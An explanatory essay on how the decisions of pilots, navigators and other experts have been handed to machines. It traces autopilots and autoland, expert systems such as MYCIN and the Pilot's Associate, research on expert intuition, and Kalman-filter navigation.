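# Handing the judgement of pilots, navigators and similar experts to machines

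## What pilots and navigators decide, and what machines now decide for them

Pilots, navigators and ship's officers guide vehicles through weather, traffic and terrain that they can only partly foresee. Until the early twentieth century they did this with their eyes, their hands and some arithmetic. Engineers have since built machines that do more and more of the work. On a routine airline flight, the crew now steer by hand for a few minutes near the ground and supervise equipment the rest of the time. Aviation and shipping, where a bad decision can kill people, therefore have about a century of experience in passing the decisions of trained people to machines.

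Pilots and navigators do four kinds of work. Steering means keeping the vehicle on a heading, height or speed already chosen. Position-finding means working out where the vehicle is from stars, radio signals or instruments. Routing means weighing distance, fuel, time and weather against each other. Dealing with the unexpected means responding to events the plan did not cover, such as an engine failure, a closed runway or a ship that fails to give way. Machines took on these tasks in roughly that order. They now do nearly all the steering and position-finding and much of the routing, but people still handle most of the unexpected events.

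Expert judgement matters most in that last kind of work, where a trained person must decide from incomplete evidence and no written procedure fully settles the question. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint body of US regulators, industry and researchers, cites US Airways Flight 1549, which hit a flock of birds in January 2009 and lost thrust in both engines. The captain could try for an airport or land on the Hudson River, and he had no time to calculate which would work. He chose the river, and US accident investigators later concluded that this gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

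The law leaves room for pilots and navigators to use their own judgement in an emergency. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), written for NASA, quotes the US rule that lets the pilot in command break any other flight rule as far as an emergency requires. The international collision regulations similarly let ships depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

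### One flight and one passage

Dispatchers and captains used to work out an airline flight's route and fuel load before departure from wind charts and tables. Software now compares routes through the forecast winds and proposes one. In the United States, the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for accepting it. A captain who distrusts the forecast can still ask for more fuel.

The crew then load the route into the flight management system, the computer that works out the aircraft's position and planned route and sends both to the autopilot. Airbus (2023) compares it to a car's satnav. *Flight Management Systems*, a technical chapter, describes the flight plan as a series of legs with constraints, such as the height at which to cross a certain point. The computer combines the legs with the aircraft's performance to predict a path through space and time. The steering functions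 then use the aircraft's current state, supplied by a navigation function, to work out how to stay on that path.

An autopilot is a simpler system that brings a craft to a course, height or speed chosen by a person or another system, and keeps it there. If a pilot dials in a heading of 270 degrees, the autopilot turns the aircraft west and holds that heading, even if there is a mountain in the way.

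Pilots normally fly the take-off themselves, and if something fails on the runway the captain has a second or two to decide whether to stop. They engage the autopilot soon after take-off. Over an ocean, a navigator once took star sights through a sextant and plotted the position at intervals; instruments now update it continuously. When a thunderstorm appears on the radar, the pilots choose which side to pass and how wide to go, and ask the controller for permission. If the destination airport closes, the flight management system can calculate whether the remaining fuel will reach another, but the captain decides whether to go there or wait. The pilots usually land by hand, and leave the landing to the autopilot mostly when fog would keep them from seeing the runway in time.

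A ship's passage is slower but divides up in much the same way. The navigating officer used to draw the route on paper charts and look along every leg for shoals. The officer still lays out the route, but on an electronic chart, and software checks it against the charted depths. Shore-based weather services propose a track across the ocean, which the master may refuse. In open water an autopilot holds the course that a helmsman once held, and a satellite receiver gives the position that an officer once worked out from the sun at noon.

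Avoiding other ships is less automated. The radar computes how close the other vessel will pass, but the officer of the watch decides whether and when to turn, under rules that require "good seamanship", which can't be fully spelled out. A local pilot comes aboard near the harbour, and people rather than machines generally berth the ship, because wind, current and tugs make every arrival a little different.

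### The order in which it happened

Steering was the first task that pilots handed to machines. On the last day of 1913, Orville Wright flew seven circuits near Dayton with his hands above his head while pendulums worked the controls. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a better device on 18 June 1914, at an aeroplane safety competition on the Seine. According to HistoryNet, his was the only one of the 57 entries with a gyroscopic stabiliser. ESC's *Celebrating 100 Years of Autopilot*, a US government newsletter article, describes how he flew past the crowd with his hands raised while his mechanic walked out on the wing.

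The device works by feedback. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation when the aircraft tilts around it, so the angle between the two measures the tilt, and the device moves the control surfaces until the angle returns to zero. Scientific American covered the demonstration that August in *The Sperry Gyroscopic Stabilizer* (1914). "Stabilizer" was accurate, since the device kept the aircraft steady but Sperry still had to know where he was and where he was going. Ships had gyroscopic automatic steering by the early 1920s.

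Automatic landing belongs with steering too, since the machine follows a path defined by a radio beam from the runway. It is usually dated from 10 June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident landed at Heathrow with eighty passengers, a week after the British authority had approved its equipment. However, the trade-journal notice *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) uses the term "Autoflare", because the part of the landing the system performed was the flare, the last raising of the nose before the wheels touch. A thread on a pilots' forum, *The first autoland in commercial service?*, says that the weather was fair, and that Pan American claimed the first passenger landing automatic in all three axes (pitch, roll and yaw) on 27 February 1967.

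Even the Pan American landing was less demanding than a landing in fog. TravelUpdate's *Which airline made the world’s first autoland in passenger service?* puts it under Category I conditions, the mildest of the official low-visibility grades, in which the pilots must see the runway or its lights by about 200 feet. It dates the first automatic passenger landing in real Category IIIa weather, when pilots may see almost nothing until just before touchdown, to 9 January 1969, by a Caravelle at Paris Orly. According to the forum thread, the French authority had approved the Caravelle for such landings in March 1967. These are enthusiasts' accounts, not official records, but they agree on the dates they share.

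The sequence illustrates an operating domain, which is the set of stated conditions (place, weather, traffic, equipment) within which a regulator has approved a machine to act. A regulator could not approve theSweeping claim that an aircraft can land itself, but could approve a particular aircraft, with particular equipment, to land itself on a runway with a suitable beam, down to a stated visibility. The domain for automatic landing widened by stages over several years.

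Machines took over position-finding in two steps. Inertial navigation reached airliners around 1970, with the Boeing 747. It starts from a known point and adds up every acceleration since, so it needs no outside signal, but its small errors accumulate over hours. The US satellite system GPS, fully operational in 1995, does not accumulate errors, but it depends on a faint radio signal that can be jammed. Many aircraft therefore carry both.

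The flight management system came between the two, so the order is only rough. Boeing began work on its version with the 767 in the late 1970s, according to a lecture notice from HAW Hamburg (2009), and the system entered service on the 757 and 767 in 1982. An engineering paper, *757/767 Flight Management System* (1980), lists flight profiles "for optimum economics" among the system's features. The airline defines the optimum by entering a number for the cost of an hour relative to the cost of fuel, and the computer finds the speeds and heights that minimise the total. The computer therefore took over the calculations involved in choosing a route, while the airline still decided how to weigh time against money and the crew still chose which storms to avoid.

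### The unexpected

Surprises are common on ordinary flights, and the equipment does not handle them all by itself. The best figures come from trained observers who sat in on 9,155 normal airline flights worldwide, and whose results went to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. Only one flight in ten ended as the crew had originally planned it and entered it in the flight management system. Adverse weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights, and an aircraft malfunction on 20%.

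These numbers include controllers' shortcuts as changes of plan, and the weather category combines light turbulence with thunderstorms. Most of the changes were presumably small, and a better machine could handle many of them. The data are also well over a decade old. Still, the figures show that crews revise the plan in the computer on nearly every flight. Holbrook and colleagues report something similar from flight tracks. Of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports, 12.4% fully kept to the published arrival path, within 300 feet vertically and a mile to either side. Nobody knows how many of the rest had a good reason, such as a storm on the path, because tracks do not record reasons.

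A smaller number of cases are harder to dismiss. Manufacturers write checklists for the failures they foresee, and the group found serious incidents for which no checklist existed. In 2005 the computers of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 used data from a sensor already known to be faulty, and the aircraft's manuals had no specific procedure for the upset that followed. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow, which had never happened before. The crew kept the wings level and the aircraft flying until it hit the ground. Operators interviewed by the group had the impression, rather than measured evidence, that such failures might be becoming more common, because modern cockpit systems are so interconnected that manufacturers struggle to test every combination.

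Airliners carry equipment that warns of terrain, issues instructions to climb or descend away from other traffic, and resists commands that would stall the wing. The stall protection helped in the Hudson landing, but none of these devices could have chosen the river as the place to land, because each was designed to respond in a fixed way to one hazard identified in advance.

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft and small jets, takes over the most decisions. Unlike an airliner's automatic landing system, it chooses the airport as well as landing the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that it was first certified in 2020. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports one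 recorded activation outside testing.

That activation came on 20 December 2025, and AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes it. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The system engaged, picked an airport near Denver, flew there, made the radio calls, lowered the flaps and wheels, landed and braked to a stop. Its radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", which was false, since both pilots were conscious throughout.

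The two pilots, whom the system had reported as incapacitated, chose to leave it on, according to the operator. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why they had lost pressure. The system was all-or-nothing, so they watched it and stood ready to take over. One success in one attempt is weak evidence that the system is reliable, and the operator has an interest in protecting its pilots' reputation. Still, the system did all four kinds of work that day, in an emergency its designers had specified beforehand, while the pilots judged whether to trust it.

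### Tasks and jobs

A job consists of a set of tasks and the responsibility for anything those tasks don't cover. Automating a task eliminates the job only if the employer no longer needs a person for the rest, or if someone else can take it on. Sperry's stabiliser took over a task that had filled much of a pilot's attention, but aircraft still needed pilots. Airline navigators, and later flight engineers, did lose their jobs, because instruments had taken over so much of their work that two pilots could do the rest.

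The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group concluded that automation had increased the knowledge and skill that pilots need. They must manage the new systems and keep older skills, such as flying approaches without vertical guidance, as a fallback. They also have to check the systems. For example, some holding patterns (the loops aircraft fly while waiting) in the flight management system's database are wrong, so pilots have to compare the stored pattern with the correct one, which may be on a different chart.

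Counts of human error are a poor guide to what would happen if pilots were removed. Holbrook and colleagues note that analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that advocates of full autonomy use this figure to argue for removing people. No comparable figure exists for the accidents that people prevent, because airlines rarely record problems that pilots deal with in passing. The missing data do not show that people are safer than machines, but they do mean that accident records alone are not enough to work out the net effect of removing the pilot.

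Anyone planning a handover therefore does better to consider one judgement at a time, under stated conditions, and ask what must be true before a machine may make it. A National Academies panel offered an answer in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). For tasks that involve little uncertainty and risk, it recommended a high level of automation, in which the machine may choose and act. For other tasks, it recommended that the machine do no more than suggest an option.

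This is sensible, and it fits the history of steering and position-finding well. But it is harder to apply than it looks, because uncertainty depends on the conditions as much as on the task. Landing is less predictable in fog with a failed instrument than in still, clear air. A task may also look predictable in the data partly because the people doing it have been making small, unrecorded corrections.

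## Turning an expert's knowledge into rules

Anyone who wants a machine to make a pilot's decision must first find out how the pilot makes it, including the small corrections that nobody records. Manuals and checklists contain part of the answer. Pilots can supply more, but experts often explain their skills badly, so psychologists and computer scientists have developed methods for drawing out their knowledge, which they call knowledge elicitation.

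### Asking the expert

The simplest method is task analysis. The analyst divides a job into goals and the goals into steps, and notes for each step what starts it, what information the person uses and how the person knows it is finished. When a crew's destination airport has just closed, for example, "choose another airport" divides into steps such as checking the fuel, getting the weather at each candidate and comparing runway lengths. The result is usually a chart. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification*, a catalogue of such methods, lists decision flow diagrams among the typical results. Such a chart is a good guide to what someone has to decide and in what order, but it reduces "weather acceptable?" to a single box and leaves out how the captain judges the weather.

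The American psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how experts make judgements. In the 1980s, while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, he, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed an interview method, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The interviewer and expert choose one real, unusual incident and go back through it with prepared questions. The interviewer does not ask for general rules. According to Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, the questions are meant to bring out how the expert told one condition from another, whether the situation seemed typical, and which cues mattered most. Klein and colleagues used the method with tank platoon leaders, paramedics and structural engineers, among others. They also proposed using it to build expert systems, programs that reason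 with rules from human specialists.

Klein's team had guessed that fire commanders under time pressure would compare just two options. Their answers showed that they usually thought of only one, as Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The commanders recognised a familiar type of fire, which brought a plan to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If the plan worked, they used it. If it had a flaw, they tried to fix it, and they moved on to another plan only when they could not. A program that listed and scored every option would therefore be a poor model of how fire commanders decide, though it might still choose good plans.

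Nurses in newborn intensive care were a harder test of the method. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter took them through particular cases and collected cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study with nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned the cues into a training course.

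That second hospital matters because people interviewed about a past decision reconstruct it. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately. A cue from an interview is a hypothesis that a designer has to check against cases before building it into a machine.

### A judgement spread over a bridge

People who interview only one expert also assume that one person holds the knowledge. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, a researcher at a US Navy laboratory and a racing-yacht navigator, made the same assumption when he went aboard a naval ship to study how individuals think at work. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he recalls that he realised how much of the thinking was shared among the crew only after his first study period at sea.

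The ship, which he calls the *Palau*, needed frequent position fixes when close to land. A team of up to ten people produced one about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks through an instrument that showed the compass bearing of whatever it pointed at, and reported the bearings over an intercom. A recorder wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. A plotter set each bearing on a protractor-like arm and drew a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship had to be somewhere on each line, so the lines from three landmarks should cross at a point. In practice they form a small triangle, and a large one is a warning that somebody has made a mistake. The plotter then projected the ship's course forward to see where it would be at the next fix, and the team chose landmarks for that fix.

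Nobody on the navigation team did any trigonometry, because the chart and the plotting arm reduced it to drawing lines. Hutchins argues that the team is a computational system with properties that its members lack. This is encouraging for an engineer, since the work is already divided into steps with definite inputs and outputs, and a satellite receiver can replace most of them together.

The arrangement had other benefits that do not appear in a diagram of the fix. People at different stations noticed different mistakes. In a technical report he co-wrote, Hutchins also points out that newcomers began with the simplest job, taking bearings, and moved up along the path the information took, so a plotter had usually been a bearing-taker. Supervisors could therefore check and help with the work below them. A former navy man in the forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* says he saw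 it done this way from 1972 to 1987, and that a separate team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and a backup. An engineer who interviewed only the navigator would learn how to fix a position but could miss most of the error-checking.

### When intuition deserves copying

A designer who has captured an expert's judgement still has to check whether it is sound. Kahneman had spent his career studying experts' errors and Klein their successes, so they began their joint paper expecting to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for sound judgement. The environment must contain regular cues to what is happening or what will happen next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a wider consensus that expertise in decisions appears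 only under identifiable conditions.

Fires and sick babies give early signs of what will happen next, so the first condition holds for fire commanders and nurses. It doesn't hold for stock pickers, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in the price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

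Landing an aircraft meets both conditions well. The view of the runway is a reliable guide to where the aircraft will touch down, and the pilot soon finds out whether the judgement was right. A review by James Shanteau, cited by Kahneman and Klein, lists test pilots among the professions with real expertise, along with chess masters and livestock judges. But a pilot's other decisions may be less well founded. A captain who loads extra fuel and does not need it learns very little about whether the caution was sensible, and hardly anybody practises ditching with real consequences. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and believe it is normal in a profession.

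The expert's confidence does not help to sort good judgements from bad ones. Confidence comes largely from how consistent the available information is, and scant, repetitive evidence can be very consistent. So the designer has to look at the task and the results, and may decide to imitate how the captain lands but replace the captain's feeling about fuel with something else.

### Formulas against clinicians

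Psychologists have tried replacing expert judgement with simple statistical formulas since the middle of the last century. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared such formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as success at college and criminal reoffending. The formulas did better in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

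The result has held up. William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2000 of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. By Kahneman and Klein's count of its results, the formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were better in 8. Grove and Meehl had reached much the same conclusion in an earlier paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. These results suggest that a formula rarely does worse than clinicians, although the two did about equally well in almost half the studies.

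An expert usually chooses what goes into a formula, as defenders of the clinician point out, but this supports dividing the work between expert and formula more than it supports leaving the decision to the clinician. Kuncel (2013) reports that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining several pieces of it into one decision. In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and for each clinician he fitted a formula that imitated how that clinician weighted the scores. On new cases, the formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas had no knowledge the clinicians lacked, but they applied the weights in the same way every time, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

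It is less clear how far this applies to flying. The studies mostly dealt with one-off forecasts about people from weak evidence, which is where consistency helps most. Kahneman and Klein add that algorithms also outperform people in highly predictable settings, where people's attention occasionally lapses. Their example is the automatic trains at airports, and holding a heading for nine hours is surely another. But building such an algorithm requires confidence in the list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. Fuel burn on a regular route easily meets these requirements, but a double engine failure over a city does not, because there is no body of similar cases.

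### How MYCIN reasoned

Expert systems were meant to go further than a weighted sum and reproduce a specialist's chain of reasoning. The best documented is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began developing in 1972. It recommended antibiotics to doctors treating blood infections and, later, meningitis, often before the laboratory had identified the organism responsible.

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of rules, each pairing conditions with a conclusion. In simplified form, one rule was that if the organism is rod-shaped, does not take up a certain stain and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. The team kept the rules separate from the program that applied them, so that a doctor could in principle add or correct a rule without reprogramming.

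The program applied the rules by backward chaining, working from the desired conclusion back to the data. Suppose the goal is to identify the organism. MYCIN finds the rules whose conclusions bear on identity and takes up the one about *Bacteroides*. That rule depends on whether the organism grows without oxygen, so this becomes the new goal, and MYCIN looks for rules that could settle it. When no rule can supply the answer, it prompts the doctor for it. Then it returns to the original rule and continues until it has tried every relevant one. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book about the project, expresses some surprise that such a simple and well-known method could reach the level of an expert.

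Backward chaining also let the program control the conversation, so it could ask questions with one- or two-word answers and did not have to interpret free text. However, a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait until MYCIN asked for it. The designers also had to write down things that no doctor would think of mentioning. For example, they added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, because without it the program could ask pointless questions about men.

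### Adding up uncertain evidence

The 0.6 in the example is a certainty factor, which measures how much more strongly an expert believes the conclusion after learning that the conditions hold. When the evidence supports the conclusion, the factor is roughly the fraction of the expert's remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a doctor thought a diagnosis 20% likely and a test result raised that to 60%, the result removed 40 of the 80 points of doubt, which gives a factor of 0.5. The factor is approximately (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence.

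If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, their combined factor is *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*). Suppose the laboratory findings support *Bacteroides* at 0.6, and a separate rule about where the infection entered the body supports it at 0.5. The first covers 0.6 of the distance to certainty and leaves 0.4. The second covers half of what is left, so the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules doesn't change the result. MYCIN ignored evidence that totalled 0.2 or less, mainly to spare the doctor useless questions. It would therefore ignore two rules at 0.1 each, which combine to 0.19.

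The arithmetic is reliable only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and in medicine they often are not. A high fever and a high white cell count, for example, are partly the same evidence. Weak evidence also adds up, so twenty rules worth 0.2 each reach about 0.99. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges these problems and says that the original attempt to justify the factors by probability theory was flawed. The numbers had also come to combine how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, because the specialists were unwilling or unable to give separate figures. In practice this did little harm. Experts needed only four or five grades of strength, and changing a 0.7 to a 0.8 rarely mattered. The factors could separate strong hypotheses from weak ones, but they were not a reliable way to rank two strong ones.

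### The test of 1979, and why no ward used the program

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors in a way that is still a good model. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN prescribed treatment for each case from a written summary, as did five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. The team added the treatment that the patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists then rated them all without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

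The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, an average of 55.5% of those from the five faculty specialists (range 42.5% to 62.5%), and 30% of the student's. MYCIN and three of the five specialists covered every treatable organism. So did the doctors who had treated the patients, but they tended to give several broad antibiotics at once. They used two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

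The test suggests that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at choosing a drug from a written summary, but not that it was better. The best specialist was only two ratings out of eighty behind it, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, four judges chose the same penicillin that it did and the other four wanted a second drug as well. People had also examined the patients, ordered the tests and decided what to write down, so MYCIN only had to combine the information they had collected, much as in the studies of formulas and clinicians.

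No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly mundane reasons. Doctors were satisfied with their own choices of antibiotics, even though studies found that those choices were often wrong. To consult the program, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that were already on another computer at Stanford. On a busy day the consultation could take half an hour or more. Two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in MYCIN's faults than in installing it.

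The project stopped active work on MYCIN in 1978, and its knowledge was outdated within five years because a new generation of antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections. Smaller changes also had to be entered by hand. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) gives the example of doctors coming to prefer one drug to a near-identical one because of reports that the second could inflame the kidneys. The team found that setting the strength of a new rule properly could require looking through the existing rules with similar evidence or conclusions, so the work grew with the rule base, although keeping the rules separate was supposed to make such updates easy.

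The same group did better with its next system, ONCOCIN, which helped manage chemotherapy and went into limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that the doctor would have filled in by hand. The doctor could change any recommendation. Much of the knowledge came from written treatment protocols, so the specialists had to supply judgement mainly for the unusual cases.

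### Into the cockpit

MYCIN's designers also released the program without its medical rules, as EMYCIN, so that others could add their own. Wyatt, a medical computing researcher in London, credits them with setting off widespread experiments with expert systems in the early 1980s. Military sponsors were interested too. Flying was an attractive target because a lone fighter pilot has more to attend to than one person can manage.

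DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the US Air Force started the Pilot's Associate programme in 1986. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each built a set of cooperating expert systems to serve as something like a second crew member. One part monitored the aircraft's equipment, another assessed threats, others proposed routes and tactics, and an interface manager selected what to show the pilot. To do that well, the interface manager had to infer the pilot's intentions without asking. Lockheed's team therefore wrote down the goals a fighter pilot might have, the plans that serve each goal and the actions that belong to each plan. The program matched the pilot's actions against this structure. If a sharp turn and a dive fitted a plan for evading a missile, it displayed the information needed for evasion. If the actions fitted no plan, the pilot had either made an error or was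 doing something the team had not listed.

The teams tested their systems with pilots in ground simulators, and the programme ended in the early 1990s without putting a complete associate into a service aircraft. The US Army adapted the approach for helicopters as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate and flew it in a modified Apache in the late 1990s, but it also never went beyond a demonstration.

Reiner Onken's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich built CASSY, the Cockpit Assistant System, for civil flying on instruments. It contained a model of what a pilot ought to do at each stage of the flight, given the flight plan and the regulations. When the crew did something else, CASSY had to determine whether they had made a mistake or had changed their minds, for example to go round a thunderstorm. It warned them if it detected a mistake and updated the plan if it detected a change of intention.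 In 1994 the developers flew it in ATTAS, a small airliner that the German aerospace centre had converted for research, with professional pilots in ordinary traffic. The flights were good evidence that such an assistant could keep up with a real flight, but they were too few to establish how often it would misinterpret a crew's actions over years of service. CASSY stayed a research system, and the Munich group went on to develop a military version.

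Both projects relied on a list of what a pilot might reasonably intend. Such a list is most complete for routine flights, when the pilot needs the least help. If the airliner that landed on the Hudson in 2009 had carried a system like this, with only airports stored as places to land, the system would have had to treat the captain's decision to land on the river as an error or as something it could not explain.

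In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders had already described the kind of problem that suited their method. The possible answers should come from a fixed list, and the data should be a snapshot rather than a changing stream. The expert should need some time to think, and the vocabulary should be small and closed. Flying is not much like this. Choosing an airport to divert to comes fairly close, but most of what a fighter pilot does in combat is very far from it.

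Another weakness of rules is that they usually omit the reasons behind them. One MYCIN rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for young children because it stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide that saving a life is worth stained teeth, but a program that has only the rule will still exclude the drug. Pilots are allowed to break flight rules in an emergency for a similar reason, but they can do so sensibly only if they know what each rule is for.

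### Dreyfus's objection

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence since the 1960s, believed that the problem was more fundamental than missing rules. In a 1980 report for the US Air Force and the book *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, set out an account of how people acquire a skill. Beginners follow rules they can apply without understanding the situation, such as "change gear at this speed". With experience, they start to recognise situations and rely less on rules. In the brothers' view, experts simply see what to do and use rules only when something goes wrong.

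If so, an engineer who asks an expert for rules is asking for something the expert no longer uses. The expert, trying to help, will recall the rules from training. A program built from them will perform like a competent trainee, and adding more rules will not make it an expert. The brothers gave an example from flying. Air Force instructors taught student pilots a fixed order for scanning their instruments, and believed they followed it themselves. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in a simulator, they found that the instructors did not follow it, and could find no other rule that they did follow.

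The psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and Kahneman and Klein agree. On this view, the expert has stored many patterns, each linked to a response, and a cue in the situation brings one to mind. A computer could do the same. Kahneman and Klein add that if an intuition is really skilled, valid cues must exist, and someone could in principle specify them even if the expert cannot. The best evidence for this is that researchers found cues the nurses had been unable to name.

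Dreyfus could answer that having a list of cues is very different from being able to see them in a particular baby. Goldberg's findings are some evidence against him, because simple formulas captured how clinicians weighed the evidence and then judged more accurately than they did. But those clinicians worked from test scores, so they didn't have to spot the cues themselves. The same is true of MYCIN. Its results refute the claim that a program built from experts' rules must fall short of experts at every task, but its designers deliberately chose a task on which specialists stop and think. Dreyfus's argument was always strongest for skills that people exercise at a glance, and MYCIN provides little evidence about those.

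Much of his argument still holds for the pilot's work. Interviews are unlikely to produce a full set of rules for judging a landing by eye, or for sensing that another ship is about to do something stupid. But his argument is about copying the expert, and a machine can do a job another way, by calculation or by learning from examples. Sperry's gyroscope, for example, kept an aircraft level by a method no pilot uses.

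## Making the machine estimate, optimise or learn

Sperry's gyroscope needed no rules from pilots, and engineers have since found other ways to do without such rules. A navigator may be unable to explain a hunch about the ship's position, but can usually say how large the error in a radio fix tends to be. That number can be more useful to an engineer than a long interview about the hunch, because a machine can calculate with it.

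### Averaging two positions

Suppose a navigator has two estimates of how far the ship has travelled since leaving harbour. Dead reckoning, which multiplies speed by time, gives 10 nautical miles. A radio fix gives 12. The navigator knows from experience that the errors in dead reckoning over this distance have a standard deviation of 2 miles, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than 2 miles. The errors in the radio fix have a standard deviation of 1 mile.

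If the two errors are independent, the best method is to weight each figure by one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Dead reckoning gets a weight of 1/4 and the radio fix a weight of 1, so the answer is (10 × 0.25 + 12 × 1) / 1.25 = 11.6 miles. A simple average would give 11 miles because it ignores the radio's greater accuracy. The variance of the result is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.89. Including the dead reckoning therefore makes the result slightly more accurate than the radio fix alone.

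The same calculation also works as a correction. The navigator starts from the dead-reckoning figure of 10 and moves 0.8 of the way towards the radio figure, which differs by 2 miles. That fraction, the gain, is the variance of the dead-reckoning figure divided by the sum of both variances, 4 / (4 + 1).

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, repeats this correction throughout the journey. Between fixes it moves the estimate forward according to the vehicle's speed and heading, and increases the variance because the prediction is imperfect. If the ship sails another 10 miles by dead reckoning, the estimate becomes 21.6. If that leg adds 1.2 to the variance, bringing it to 2.0, the next radio fix gets a gain of 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. If no fix arrives, the variance keeps growing, so the next fix will count for more. The plotter on Hutchins's *Palau* did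 something similar by hand, projecting the course forward and then correcting it from landmarks.

Practical filters estimate speed, direction and instrument errors along with position. They also track how the errors in these estimates are linked. If a small heading error would push the ship steadily to the left, the filter uses a fix to the left of the predicted position to correct its heading estimate as well.

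Inertial navigation suits this treatment. Radio and satellite fixes are rougher than an inertial position but don't drift, so a filter can use them to estimate the inertial position's drift and subtract it.

*On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing drone that estimated its position 200 times a second from its camera and motion sensors. The estimate drifted badly during fast manoeuvres, and the only landmarks at known places were the gates the drone had to fly through. The software found a gate's four corners in the camera image, worked out the drone's position from their apparent shape, and compared this with a map of the track. A Kalman filter used the difference as a measurement of the drift.

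People still have to give such a system the map, a model of how the vehicle moves, and the likely size of each error. Bosello and colleagues estimated the error of a gate sighting from repeated random trials and set another number for how quickly the drift might change. Nobody had to explain how a good pilot judges position. But if the engineers get the error sizes wrong, the filter gives too much weight to one instrument.

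The stated accuracy can mislead too. In the example, the deviation of 0.89 was calculated only from the deviations of 2 and 1, not from the readings. If the radio fix had been 30 miles instead of 12, the formula would have given 26 miles, with the same deviation of 0.89. A navigator would see at once that either the prediction or the fix was badly wrong. Designers therefore often add a test that discards any measurement too far from the prediction. This works well while the prediction is good, but if the prediction goes wrong, the test can discard the fixes that would have corrected it.

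In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a racing drone that turned so violently that its accelerometer reached its 16 g limit and gave wildly wrong readings. The filter's estimate soon diverged from the drone's real position, and the drone crashed several times. The team then made the software calculate the drone's expected acceleration and compare it with the accelerometer reading. When the two differed too much, the filter used the calculated value and gave more weight to the camera. One flight controller had crashed on two of its four flights before this change and completed all three afterwards. Seven flights are too few to measure reliability, but the corrected filter also tracked the earlier crashes accurately when the team ran it on the recorded data.

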